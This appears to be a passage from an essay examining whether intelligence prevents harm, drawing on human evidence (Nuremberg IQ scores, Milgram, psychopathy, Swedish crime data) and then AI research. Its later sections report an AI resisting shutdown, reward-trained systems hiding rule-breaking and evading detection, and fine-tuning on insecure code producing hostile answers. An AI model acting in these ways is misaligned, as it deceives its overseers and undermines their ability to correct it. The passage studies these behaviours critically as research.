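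An agent has to be coherent over time. Petersen discusses Hortense, Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day, so she has to hire thugs to carry her there. A coherent agent avoids such conflicts with its future self by treating that self's goals as its own.

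Software can copy and split itself, so a machine will find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant. Petersen argues that there is also no sharp line between the machine and its designers, whose purposes it inherited. A machine built to make paperclips can work out why its designers wanted them and why they wouldn't want to be turned into them. The designers inherited their purposes from other people, so the machine ends up reconciling everybody's goals, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

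He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. That is lower than his confidence in any single step of his argument, because every step has to be right. For example, six independent steps that were each 82% likely would all be true about 30% of the time. He also admits that the argument may not cover goals simple enough to program exactly, such as making clips of one precise alloy and shape. If a goal like that can drive a superintelligence, he thinks we are still in serious trouble.

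The step from descendants back to designers is the hardest part of Petersen's argument to accept. A woman may know that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm, and still become a dentist without being incoherent. Similarly, a machine could know exactly what its designers wanted without adopting those goals. Coherence also doesn't determine how much each person's goals should count, so a machine could reconcile everyone's goals while giving nearly all the weight to its owner's. People already work out vague goals in roughly the way Petersen describes, and some of them still become greedy and indifferent to others.

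### Too sensible to follow an absurd order

An intelligent machine might also seem too sensible to hurt people by misreading its instructions. Suppose someone tells an AI to maximise human happiness and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. Loosemore (2014) argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that this story contradicts itself.

A machine that clever would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts are fuzzy, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. If the programmers tell it that the drip is a mistake of this kind, it has good reason to reconsider. It could reply "I don't care" only if it were designed to treat its conclusions as infallible, even though it would know that they aren't.

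Loosemore thinks people believe such stories because they imagine AI as a rigid logic engine. He prefers designs in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so that one badly written goal can't control the whole system. He pointed out that nobody had built a rigid logic engine with human-level abilities, while about seven billion human minds already worked the other way.

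He is probably right that a human-level AI would know what the programmers meant. Bill Hibbard had made a similar point about Yudkowsky's example of an AI that learns to value smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky quotes Hibbard's reply that a system better than people at recognising expressions would not be fooled by such pictures.

An agent can understand an instruction without wanting to carry it out as intended. A tax lawyer can know what parliament meant by a law and still use a loophole in it. If a machine's goal is to raise dopamine levels and its programmers protest that they meant something else, the machine learns what they meant but has no reason to change its plan unless it already cares about that.

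Developers could try to make an AI care about morality as well as understand it. Yudkowsky warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might find it easiest to rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because a machine that has to check with its programmers before acting would have to ask before rewiring them. His answer is good only if the duty to ask always overrides the machine's other aims. In either case, people's safety would depend on a rule that someone built in. The seven billion people Loosemore uses as examples also include many who went ahead after everyone had told them they were making a mistake.

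### Pinker on reason and violence

Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the centuries and that people's growing ability to reason is one of the causes, along with others such as stronger states and trade. Scores on intelligence tests rose through the twentieth century, especially on questions that require abstract thinking. Someone used to thinking abstractly can more easily imagine changing places with a victim, or see a feud as a problem that both families share. It is also hard to convince others that my interests matter more than theirs just because I am me.

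If Pinker is right, history supports the claim that understanding morality tends to make agents less harmful, but not the claim that it necessarily stops them from doing harm, since violence fell without disappearing. Researchers dispute how far war has declined, because a few enormous wars account for so many of the deaths. Police and courts, rather than moral understanding, may explain much of the fall in murder.

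Pinker also says the argument applies only to reasoners who care about their own well-being and live among others who can help or hurt them. A machine that nobody could help or hurt would not meet the second condition. Fox and Shulman found the same weakness in relying on fear and hope of gain. Pinker regards goals as separate from intelligence, so he argues that an intelligent machine needn't want to dominate anyone, but he doesn't conclude that it must be kind.

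### The argument tested on people

A human-level AI would be able to understand moral reasons about as well as a capable person can. Whether this understanding stops people from doing harm is therefore a fair test of whether it would guarantee that the AI avoids harm.

Some people who think hard about morality get it badly wrong. Aristotle, one of the best reasoners in history, argued that some people are slaves by nature.

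Some people use their intelligence to excuse what they already want. An embezzler who is good at arguing can persuade himself that he is only borrowing the money. Yudkowsky says that as a young man he was skilled at refuting objections but never examined his own view as severely. He asked whether he was allowed to believe the conclusions he liked and whether he was forced to believe the ones he disliked.

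People often do what they know is wrong. For example, a man leaving a party might know that he is too drunk to drive and that driving would be wrong, but drive home anyway to avoid paying for a taxi.

Internalism is consistent with all of this. An internalist would predict the driver's hesitation, because the driver's judgement gave him some motive to leave the car behind, though not a strong enough one. Internalists claim only that w, the weight a planner gives to avoiding harm, is above zero for anyone who sincerely judges harm to be wrong. The planner that had to choose between plans A and B still picked the harmful one whenever w was below 0.8.

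Understanding morality would guarantee that an agent avoids doing harm only if moral judgement always outweighed every other motive, which is much more than internalists usually claim. Even then, the agent would still cause harm by accident.

Someone who thinks understanding morality prevents harm could follow Socrates, who held that nobody knowingly does wrong. On that view, the driver may have stopped understanding that his action was wrong when he started the car. But if capable people can lose that understanding, so can a machine that is only as capable as they are.

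The driver's other desires are a more promising explanation. He was drunk and tired and wanted to go to bed, and evolution has given all of us tempers and appetites that conflict with our better judgement. A machine without them might have nothing that outweighs even a weak moral motive. If no harmful plan brought more reward than a harmless one, any w above zero would be enough for the machine to choose the harmless plan.

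This is a reason to think that an AI might behave better than people who know the same moral truths. But its good conduct would then depend on its other goals, and giving it a job adds another goal. If an AI has to cut a hospital's costs, the cheapest plan may leave some patients without treatment.

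## What the human evidence shows about intelligence and harm

One capable person who chose to hurt somebody is enough to refute the necessity claim. Many people have done terrible things, but we rarely have a measure of their intelligence. The Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg are an exception, because they took intelligence tests in prison.

### The Nuremberg defendants

In 1945 the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley and the psychologist Gustave Gilbert examined the Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg. According to *Psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale Deciphers Psyche of Nazi Leaders in New Book* (Davies), they used interviews, IQ tests and Rorschach inkblots. Gilbert kept talking to the defendants throughout the trial and recorded what they told him in *The Nuremberg Diary* (Gilbert, 1971), first published in 1947.

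Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average person scores 100. According to The Vintage News (2016), the 21 Nuremberg defendants averaged 128, and only about 2.2% of people score that high. The top score, 143, belonged to Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of Germany's central bank, but the court acquitted him, as Everything Everywhere's *The Nuremberg Personality Tests* points out. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who was convicted, scored 141. He governed the occupied Netherlands and was responsible for deporting tens of thousands of Jews to concentration camps. Admiral Karl Dönitz scored 138. Famous Trials, a website about historic court cases, cites his order forbidding submarine crews to rescue enemy survivors of sunken ships. Without Schacht and the two other acquitted men, the average is still about 127.

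The scores are not very precise. Gilbert gave an adapted American test in German. The test also allows for age, so an older man could get the same score as a younger one with fewer correct answers. Even if every score were 20 points too high, though, the defendants would still have averaged 108.

A more important limitation is that these men were on trial because they had run ministries, armies and banks, and the leaders of almost any government would probably score well. Their results show that high intelligence didn't prevent these men from committing atrocities, but not whether intelligent people are more or less likely than others to commit them.

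Kelley didn't think the Nuremberg defendants were insane. He saw them as egocentric men without much conscience, but also as ordinary ones, "similar to many top executives", according to Jewish Currents. Experts who later compared the defendants' inkblot test results with those of clergymen couldn't tell which were which, though that may reflect the test's limits more than any similarity between the men. Gilbert disagreed with Kelley and regarded Hermann Göring as a psychopath. Even if Gilbert was right, and a healthy mind with the same intelligence would have behaved differently, Göring's IQ of 138 makes him a counterexample to the claim that intelligence prevents harm.

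### Homicide and war

Researchers have never tested the intelligence of most killers, but killers are numerous. In 2024, 5.1 of every 100,000 people worldwide were victims of intentional homicide, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). That is more than 400,000 people in a year. At that rate, about one person in 250 would die by homicide over 80 years.

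These figures don't include the killers' abilities, but it is hard to believe that all of them lacked general intelligence, since some of the killings took planning. Organised crime and gangs accounted for about 22% of homicides, according to UNODC's *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021*. Partners and family members, who knew their victims well, were responsible for almost 60% of the killings of women in 2024, so understanding how another person thinks and feels doesn't reliably protect that person.

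The rate also varies far more than intelligence could easily explain. It was 19.3 per 100,000 in Latin America and the Caribbean, where gangs and organised crime do more damage than anywhere else, and 0.9 in eastern and south-eastern Asia. The global rate fell by 14% between 2015 and 2024, but people can't have become much more intelligent in that time. Some of the figures are uncertain, particularly for sub-Saharan Africa, where several countries have little data.

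Wars killed at least 37,163 civilians in 2025. The true number may be closer to 50,000, because the UN couldn't establish whether another 13,165 of the dead were civilians. The recorded total was 23% lower than in 2024, but the UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions* notes that the 2024 figure includes deaths from earlier years in Syria that became known only after the regime changed. The count includes civilians whom soldiers targeted, civilians whose deaths they accepted as a side effect, and civilians they hit by mistake. In all three cases, people capable of running an army organised the fighting.

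Capable people often do harm in much less dramatic ways, such as bribery. Across 139 countries, about 17% of people who had dealt with a public official in the past year had paid a bribe or been asked for one.

### Obedience to a harmful order

Soldiers and officials often do harm because someone tells them to. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, tested how far ordinary people would go when instructed to hurt a stranger. For the version he published in 1963, he recruited 40 men from around New Haven for what he said was a study of memory. Each man met a second man who posed as a volunteer but worked for Milgram, and a rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher".

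The other man, the "learner", sat strapped to a chair in the next room. Whenever he got an answer wrong, the teacher had to press a switch that seemed to give him an electric shock. The shocks began at 15 volts and rose in 15-volt steps to 450. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped responding. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prompts in turn, the last being "You have no other choice, you must go on."

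Of the 40 men, 26 went to 450 volts, and none stopped before 300. When Milgram described the experiment to Yale students, they expected about 1% of participants to go to the end.

The learner never received a shock, so the experiment measures what people were willing to do. Most of the men plainly disliked doing it, and they sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter. In terms of the planner that weighs reward against harm, they gave some weight to the learner's pain but more to the experimenter's instructions.

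Milgram didn't measure his participants' intelligence, but their education ranged from unfinished elementary school to doctorates. He later reported that the better educated were somewhat more likely to refuse, which fits the tendency claim, though education is only a rough guide to intelligence. Circumstances made a much larger difference. When Milgram put the learner in the same room, 40% of participants gave the strongest shock. When they had to force his hand onto a metal plate, 30% did. About 20% did when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and 10% when two other apparent teachers refused to go on. Milgram recruited similar people for each version, so differences in intelligence can't explain a range from 65% to 10%.

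Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). To avoid putting people through the same distress, he stopped everyone at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. He also turned away volunteers who seemed likely to find it too upsetting. Of 40 participants, 28 (70%) were ready to continue when he stopped them, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) at the same point in Milgram's version. Seeing someone else refuse made little difference this time, with 19 of 30 (63%) still ready to continue.

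Burger stopped his study at 150 volts because 79% of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the end. If the same had been true of Burger's participants, about 55% of them would have reached 450 volts, but nobody knows whether they would have. Alan Elms, who had worked with Milgram, called the new study "obedience lite" because it stops before the learner screams and falls silent.

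Critics also doubt that Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. In his follow-up questionnaire, about 56% said they fully believed the learner was in pain, and another 24% said they had some doubts but thought he probably was. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) examined an unpublished analysis by one of Milgram's assistants. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed gave weaker shocks on average than those who didn't. So the share of people who would knowingly torture a stranger is probably lower than Milgram's 65%. Recordings also show that the experimenter sometimes went beyond his four prompts and argued at length with people who wanted to stop.

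These criticisms reduce the estimate, but not to zero. Some people who fully believed in the shocks still went to 450 volts.

### Normal test scores without social restraint

Most people have something that holds them back from hurting others. Certain brain injuries seem to show that intelligence and this restraint can be lost separately, which would mean that intelligence alone does not provide the restraint.

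The best-known patient is EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He was a successful accountant and a respected family man. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour along with much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. He went into business with a man his family had warned him about, lost his savings, couldn't keep a job, and divorced twice.

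EVR still knew how people ought to behave. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested him in 1991, he thought of as many solutions to social problems as healthy people did, predicted what each solution would lead to, and reasoned normally about moral dilemmas. In another study, he and similar patients looked at disturbing pictures, such as mutilated bodies. They showed almost none of the usual slight sweating unless they had to describe what they saw. Damasio proposed that we normally attach feelings to the options we consider, and that these feelings steer us away from bad ones before we finish reasoning.

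EVR mostly damaged his own life. He also kept failing to get what he wanted, so he wasn't very intelligent if intelligence means skill at planning and finding means to ends. A defender of the necessity claim could reasonably say that the surgery removed a part of his intelligence that the tests don't measure. His case shows that a high test score and knowledge of social rules aren't enough for good conduct, but it doesn't show whether skill at practical planning would be.

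People who suffer this damage as infants behave worse. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described a woman and a man in their early twenties. A car had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the man when he was three months old. Both came from stable, middle-class homes and had normal intelligence. The woman stole from her family and other children, lied constantly, and dangerously neglected her baby. The man also stole, and he assaulted people. Neither showed guilt, and punishment made no lasting difference.

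Unlike EVR, these two also reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas, focusing mostly on avoiding punishment. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the two had never learned the rules that EVR had picked up before his operation. The review *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025) similarly distinguishes basic mental abilities from "mindware", the principles and habits of thought that people learn, including moral ones. People may lack some mindware or have a faulty version of it, often without noticing.

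Two patients can't show how often such injuries lead to harm, and other parts of their brains may have developed abnormally too. Larger studies also suggest a link. Jordan Grafman and colleagues (1996) studied 279 Vietnam veterans with penetrating head wounds and found more aggression among those with ventromedial damage, though it was usually verbal confrontation rather than assault.

### Psychopathy and intelligence

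Psychopaths lack restraint even though they have no obvious injury. Psychologists usually identify them with Robert Hare's checklist, which scores a person from 0 to 2 on each of 20 traits, including lack of remorse, manipulativeness and impulsiveness. Films tend to portray psychopaths as brilliant, and an older clinical tradition treated superficial charm and good intelligence as part of the condition.

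Studies have found almost no relationship between psychopathy and intelligence. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) reached this result by combining 48 samples. A larger meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of about −0.07, which means that intelligence statistically accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in psychopathy. If psychopathy roughly measures how little someone cares about others, these findings are close to the view that intelligence and goals vary independently.

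A near-zero correlation between intelligence and psychopathy is evidence against the strongest form of the tendency claim, that more intelligent people care more about others. But many of the samples came from prisons. If intelligent psychopaths are better at avoiding prison, these samples will contain too few of them, and the true correlation could be slightly higher.

Psychopaths may also know what other people consider wrong. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. In two of the dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes, by diverting it towards one person in the first case and by pushing a man into its path in the second. Most people find pushing the man much less acceptable than diverting the trolley,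 though one person dies either way. The psychopaths' judgements followed the same pattern as those of the other two groups.

The second half of the paper's title goes further than the experiment, which didn't measure whether anyone cared. With groups this small, the experiment would also usually miss any difference below about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large difference. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopaths with little anxiety were more willing than other prisoners to approve of harming someone directly. Even so, no one has shown that psychopaths, the closest match psychologists have found to the philosophers' amoralist, are generally unable to tell what others will call wrong.

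### A reflex against violence

James Blair proposed an explanation of what psychopaths lack. When two dogs fight, the loser may expose its throat, and the winner then usually stops. Blair suggested that people have a similar violence inhibition mechanism, which works in roughly this way:

1. A child hits another child, who starts to cry.
2. The sight and sound of distress make the first child freeze or draw back, and feel bad.
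3. After this has happened enough times, the thought of hitting someone is unpleasant in itself.
4. The child comes to regard hitting as wrong, even when no adult forbids it.

On this account, restraint begins with a reflex that does not depend on planning or prediction. A child who lacked the reflex could be as intelligent as other children and still think hitting is no worse than talking in class.

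Blair and colleagues (1997) showed pictures to 18 psychopaths and 18 other prisoners. The psychopaths sweated less than the others at pictures of people in distress, but about as much at threatening ones. Milgram's results also fit the idea that reacting to other people's distress helps keep us from harming them, since fewer participants continued to the maximum shock when they could see the person they believed they were shocking.

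Most children from about the age of four think that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with permission. In 1995 Blair predicted that psychopaths would treat both kinds of act as wrong only because they broke a rule. The ten psychopaths he tested in secure hospitals did fail to distinguish the two kinds, but they said that all the acts would be wrong even with permission. Blair suspected that they wanted to impress the staff so that they would be released. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tried to remove this temptation by telling 109 prisoners in advance that half the acts on a list were wrong only because of a rule. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores were no worse at identifying those acts.

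The philosopher Shaun Nichols objects that distress alone can't explain judgements of wrongness. Earthquake victims cry too, and we find this painful to watch, but we don't think the earthquake did anything wrong. He argues that people also need rules about what is forbidden, which the bad feeling strengthens. Blair later replaced his proposal with a broader theory about how people learn from emotion.

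Nichols's objection is about how people come to judge acts wrong, so distress could still restrain them from doing harm. If this restraint is partly a reflex, the reflex is weak. Most of Milgram's participants pressed the next switch even after they heard the learner pounding on the wall.

### Intelligence and violent crime

The evidence so far supports the compatibility claim. Testing the tendency claim requires comparing many people of different ability. Sweden has unusually good records for this because, for decades, nearly every Swedish man took an intelligence test at about 18 when he reported for military service.

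In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) matched intelligence test scores to court records up to 2009 for 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975. The test used a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Among the brothers they studied, men convicted of a violent crime averaged 3.8, compared with 5.2 for the rest. The proportion convicted fell at every step up the scale. A rough calculation from the model for full brothers puts that proportion at about 20% for men with the lowest score and 1% for men with the highest.

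The relationship is strong, but the two groups' scores overlap a great deal. Roughly a third of the men with convictions had average scores or better.

Intelligence may not be the cause, since a violent, chaotic home could both lower a child's test scores and teach him to fight. Adjusting for family income, living with a single mother and the size of the home town hardly changed the result, but these are crude measures of a childhood. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers, who share much more than family income. The table gives their coefficients, which measure how steeply the risk falls with each extra point. As an illustration, the last column starts from a man with a 6.6% risk of conviction, the rate among full brothers, and gives the risk for someone who scores two points higher.

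| Comparison | Coefficient (95% confidence interval) | Risk with two more points |
|---|---|---|
| All men | −0.19 (−0.19 to −0.18) | 3.0% |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.16 (−0.18 to −0.14) | 3.4% |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.13 (−0.15 to −0.11) | 3.9% |
| Full brothers | −0.10 (−0.11 to −0.09) | 4.4% |

Differences in score mattered less between men who had more in common. Some of this drop is an artefact, because brothers tend to get similar scores, so luck on the day of the test makes up more of the difference between them. But luck alone would have brought the figure for full brothers down only to between −0.17 and −0.14. The rest probably comes from things brothers share when they grow up together, such as how their parents treated them.

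A real difference remains between brothers from the same home, but intelligence may not be the cause. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, so the brother who scores lower may also be more impulsive, and that impulsiveness could get him into fights. Frisell and colleagues say their method can't separate the effects of intelligence from those of impulsiveness.

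The records also include only convicted men. A cleverer offender may leave less evidence, lie more convincingly to the police, and do better in court. Frisell and colleagues think it likely that this explains part of the relationship. It would be surprising if it explained all of it, because if men at the top and bottom of the scale were equally violent, those at the top would have to be about 20 times better at avoiding conviction. Earlier studies also found that people with lower scores admitted to more delinquency when researchers asked them, though a cautious person may lie to researchers too.

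### Intelligence and helping others

*An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) linked 1.2 million Swedes' scores on the same military tests to official records of whether they gave to charity, voted, or had an environmentally friendly car. Using these records avoids a common problem with surveys, in which people claim to have voted when they haven't.

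Men with higher scores were more likely to do all three. According to the 2023 version of the paper, the top scorers were more than five times as likely to have given to charity as the bottom scorers. The researchers then compared each man in 5,890 pairs of male twins with his brother, adjusting for a military assessment of personality. The table shows how much more likely each behaviour was for each additional standard deviation of intelligence.

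| Behaviour | All men | Within pairs of twins |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity, 2012–2015 | 41% | 26% |
| Voted in the 2009 European election | 30% | 11% |
| Household had an eco-friendly car, 2007–2015 | 14% | 13% |

Family background seems to explain much of the relationship for voting and less of it for charity. The result for cars was only just statistically significant among the twins. Elinder and Erixson couldn't tell identical twins from fraternal ones, so the comparison controls for only some of the genetic differences.

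PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* reports that adjusting for income hardly weakened the relationship, even though clever people tend to earn more and can better afford to give. Education explained part of it, perhaps because schools teach civic duties. If so, part of the apparent effect of intelligence comes from what intelligent people are taught.

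In Uppsala University's *Intelligence linked to behaviors that benefit society* (2025), Erixson says the result "supports findings from previous studies." It does match earlier surveys, but laboratory games, in which people divide real money with strangers, are much less consistent. Some have found that more intelligent players give more, some that they give less, and some no difference. One found that they were more likely to betray their partner in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so the partner couldn't retaliate. Charitable giving in Sweden is less anonymous than these games, and people may give or vote partly because others approve.

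Helping is also different from not harming. Someone who never gives to charity may not have harmed anyone, and a swindler can donate some of what he steals. The Swedish figures for charity therefore support the tendency claim less directly than the figures for violence do.

### Weaker moral convictions

A British study found what looks like the opposite, that people with higher cognitive ability tended to care less about moral values. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates, of the University of Edinburgh, tested people's verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning and asked how much they cared about six values: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes two samples, one of 463 people who completed both parts and one of 857, for which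 the researchers registered their predictions in advance.

People with higher intelligence scores put less weight on all six values, in both samples. Many people would expect this for authority and purity, but would expect intelligent people to put more weight on care and equality. The differences were modest and similar for men and women. Zakharin and Bates suggest that analytical thinkers are less ready to trust a gut feeling that something is wrong.

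This finding counts against the view that intelligence strengthens moral feeling. It counts less against the tendency claim, because the study measured people's stated values, not their behavior. Someone who gives "care" a 3 out of 5 may treat people no worse than someone who gives it a 5. Intelligent people may also be more reluctant to agree strongly with any general statement because they have thought of exceptions, which would lower their scores on every value.

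The Swedish evidence on stated values also points the other way. Elinder and Erixson matched a survey of 581 men to their military test results, and those who scored one standard deviation higher rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic. The two studies used different questions in different countries, and neither found a large effect. *Intelligence and Moral Development* criticises many earlier studies for how they chose participants and measured intelligence, so older work is unlikely to settle the matter. What people do is better evidence about the tendency claim than what they say, and the Swedish records on violence favour it.

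### How much harm one person can do

The Swedish crime figures count offenders rather than victims, so a man who once punched someone outside a bar counts the same as a man who killed several people. If intelligent people harm others less often but do more harm when they try, counting offenders will make them look safer than they are.

Suppose that 1 in 100 people of average ability attacks one person, and that only 1 in 200 very able people attacks anyone, but each attacker has ten victims. Then 10,000 people of average ability would attack 100 people, and 10,000 very able people would attack 500.

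These numbers are invented, and nobody has good data on how harm per offender varies with intelligence. Some cases do show how a more capable offender can do more harm. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered patients with injections of diamorphine, a strong painkiller. A public inquiry concluded that he had killed about 250 people over more than 20 years. He knew from his training how to kill quietly, had access to the drug through his position, and signed many of the death certificates himself. A less capable man might have wanted to do the same, but he wouldn't have become a doctor, and someone would probably have caught him sooner.

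Seyss-Inquart needed even less contact with his victims. He had qualified as a lawyer and risen through politics, and by 1940 he could have people deported by signing an order. The tendency claim is a comparison of agents "other things being equal", but a person's intelligence tends to affect other things, including how much power they have.

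## Whether the comparison with humans carries over to machines

Shipman, Seyss-Inquart and Milgram's volunteers all had bodies, parents and evolved brains, while a human-level AI might have none of these. These differences can't be used to defend the claim that a human-level AI would necessarily avoid harming people, because that claim is about intelligence alone. They do affect how likely a machine is to hurt people, but not all of them make it safer.

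### Drives that come from evolution

Many killings come from jealousy, rivalry or wounded pride, which a machine may not feel. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because our ancestors were often violent primates who used intelligence to gain status. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win a fight but don't make it want one. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males, which compete for mates, frequently fight. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so on this view they have no survival instinct and no urge to dominate.

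Steven Pinker agrees. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his complaint that stories about robots taking over project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

This argument is convincing about some motives, since a machine has no obvious reason to kill an unfaithful partner. But in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, points out a gap in it. Evolution produces a survival instinct, but that doesn't mean nothing else could. The coffee robot has no such instinct, yet it resists being switched off because it can't make coffee while it is off. Turner credits Zador and LeCun with one good question: why would an objective that people choose have to reward seeking power? It wouldn't have to, but people could easily choose one that does and not notice.

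Zador and LeCun also accept that people could use AI as a weapon. At worst, they write, armies of superintelligent robots might fight World War III under human command. The commanders would be to blame, but the robots would still have killed people despite their intelligence.

### Sympathy comes from evolution too

Evolution gave people kindness as well as aggression. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, claims in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that all human desires, even the desire for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives. If he is right, a machine that did not evolve will lack the innate drives that lead people to be kind or cruel.

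A machine with neither spite nor sympathy would have a w of zero in the planner that weighs reward against harm. It would have no wish to hurt anyone, but it would still choose a harmful plan over a harmless one that earned slightly less reward.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes calls the most important of these drives Approval Reward. Suppose you and Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. If she seems pleased, your brain treats that as a reward, and if she seems upset, as a punishment. Your brain then extends this to when Zoe isn't there, so that merely imagining what she would think feels good or bad. Byrnes thinks this happens thousands of times a day in most people. It would explain why somebody saving up for a car feels proud long before they own one, and why most people follow rules even when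 nobody is watching.

Ordinary reward training may not have this effect. Byrnes expects that if you secretly press a reward button each time you notice your robot following a rule, the robot will learn to want you to notice. It could still break the rule whenever it was sure you weren't looking. He argues that people can't escape Approval Reward so easily, because it responds to their thoughts, which they can't hide from their own brains.

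The implications for AI depend on how engineers build it. Byrnes expects human-level AI to learn mainly by acting and receiving rewards. It would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote one in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence, he adds that such systems search for any action that achieves the objective. A machine that has to keep someone happy might forcibly drug them, and one that loses points for lying might learn to avoid getting caught.

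Language models acquire most of their abilities by imitating human writing, and Byrnes agrees that they pick up some of the behaviour that Approval Reward causes in people. He declines to say whether this would last in more powerful models, because he doesn't think language models will ever reach human level. A reader of his 2026 post objected that a model could learn from people how to pursue distant goals without becoming ruthless, because people do. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about models that spend the equivalent of centuries making discoveries in a sealed box. He argued that the influence of human examples would gradually disappear as the models kept what worked and dropped what didn't. This may be true, but the argument is about a system that has gone far beyond its human examples, so it is weaker evidence about one that has just matched a capable person.

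Giving a machine Approval Reward wouldn't make it harmless either. Milgram's volunteers probably kept pressing the switches partly because they didn't want to displease the experimenter. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes how someone can come to take pride in knowing all about Disney princesses because the older children at school admire it. A machine with the same drive might take pride in whatever the people around it admired, and some people admire ruthlessness. Byrnes has strong doubts about whether the drive would work as intended in an AI.

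### What a machine inherits from people

An AI could inherit human motives without evolving if engineers copied them. A brain emulation would be a computer simulation of one person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. The argument from human example would apply to it almost unchanged, since an emulation of Harold Shipman would presumably still want to kill patients. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, therefore treat the safety of brain-based AI as a different problem from the safety of AI that engineers design from scratch. For brain-based AI, the task is to keep its values human and protect them from moral corruption and from hardware and software faults.

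Nobody is close to emulating a person. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map is only part of what a simulation would need.

Language models inherit from people more loosely. To predict text well, a model must predict both what a poisoner writes to his accomplice and what a nurse writes to the victim's family, so it learns to produce both. Which of the two it resembles when it gives advice or acts depends on further training, and recent experiments suggest that the resemblance can change surprisingly easily.

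In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. When the researchers then asked the model eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In another version, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model trained on these stayed normal. The code was the same in both versions, so the character implied by the first set of examples, someone who quietly sabotages the people he works for, seems to have made the difference.

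In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside such models and found a pattern of internal activity that became stronger after this kind of bad training. In ordinary text, the same pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model behave badly, and weakening it made a badly trained model behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was also enough to restore a model. So a model that has learned to be polite can still draw on both the cruelty and the conscience in human writing.

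What people write about AI also affects how models behave. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra stories about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful options more often, while extra stories about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these differences but didn't remove them. The models were small by current standards, and the tests measured which option a model picked in a written scenario.

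Models can also exaggerate a human tendency. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with people on moral dilemmas. Like people, the models preferred harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting, but their preference was considerably stronger. They were also more willing than people to make sacrifices for a group. The researchers traced the exaggerated bias mainly to the training that turns a model into a chatbot, rather than to the human text the model learned from. A model that leans too far towards doing nothing will sometimes let people come to harm that a person would have prevented.

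These results support Heylighen's view that language models acquire human values, but those values include bad ones. They also suggest that developers can control which values prevail in a model more than parents can in a child.

### Training a machine to be harmless

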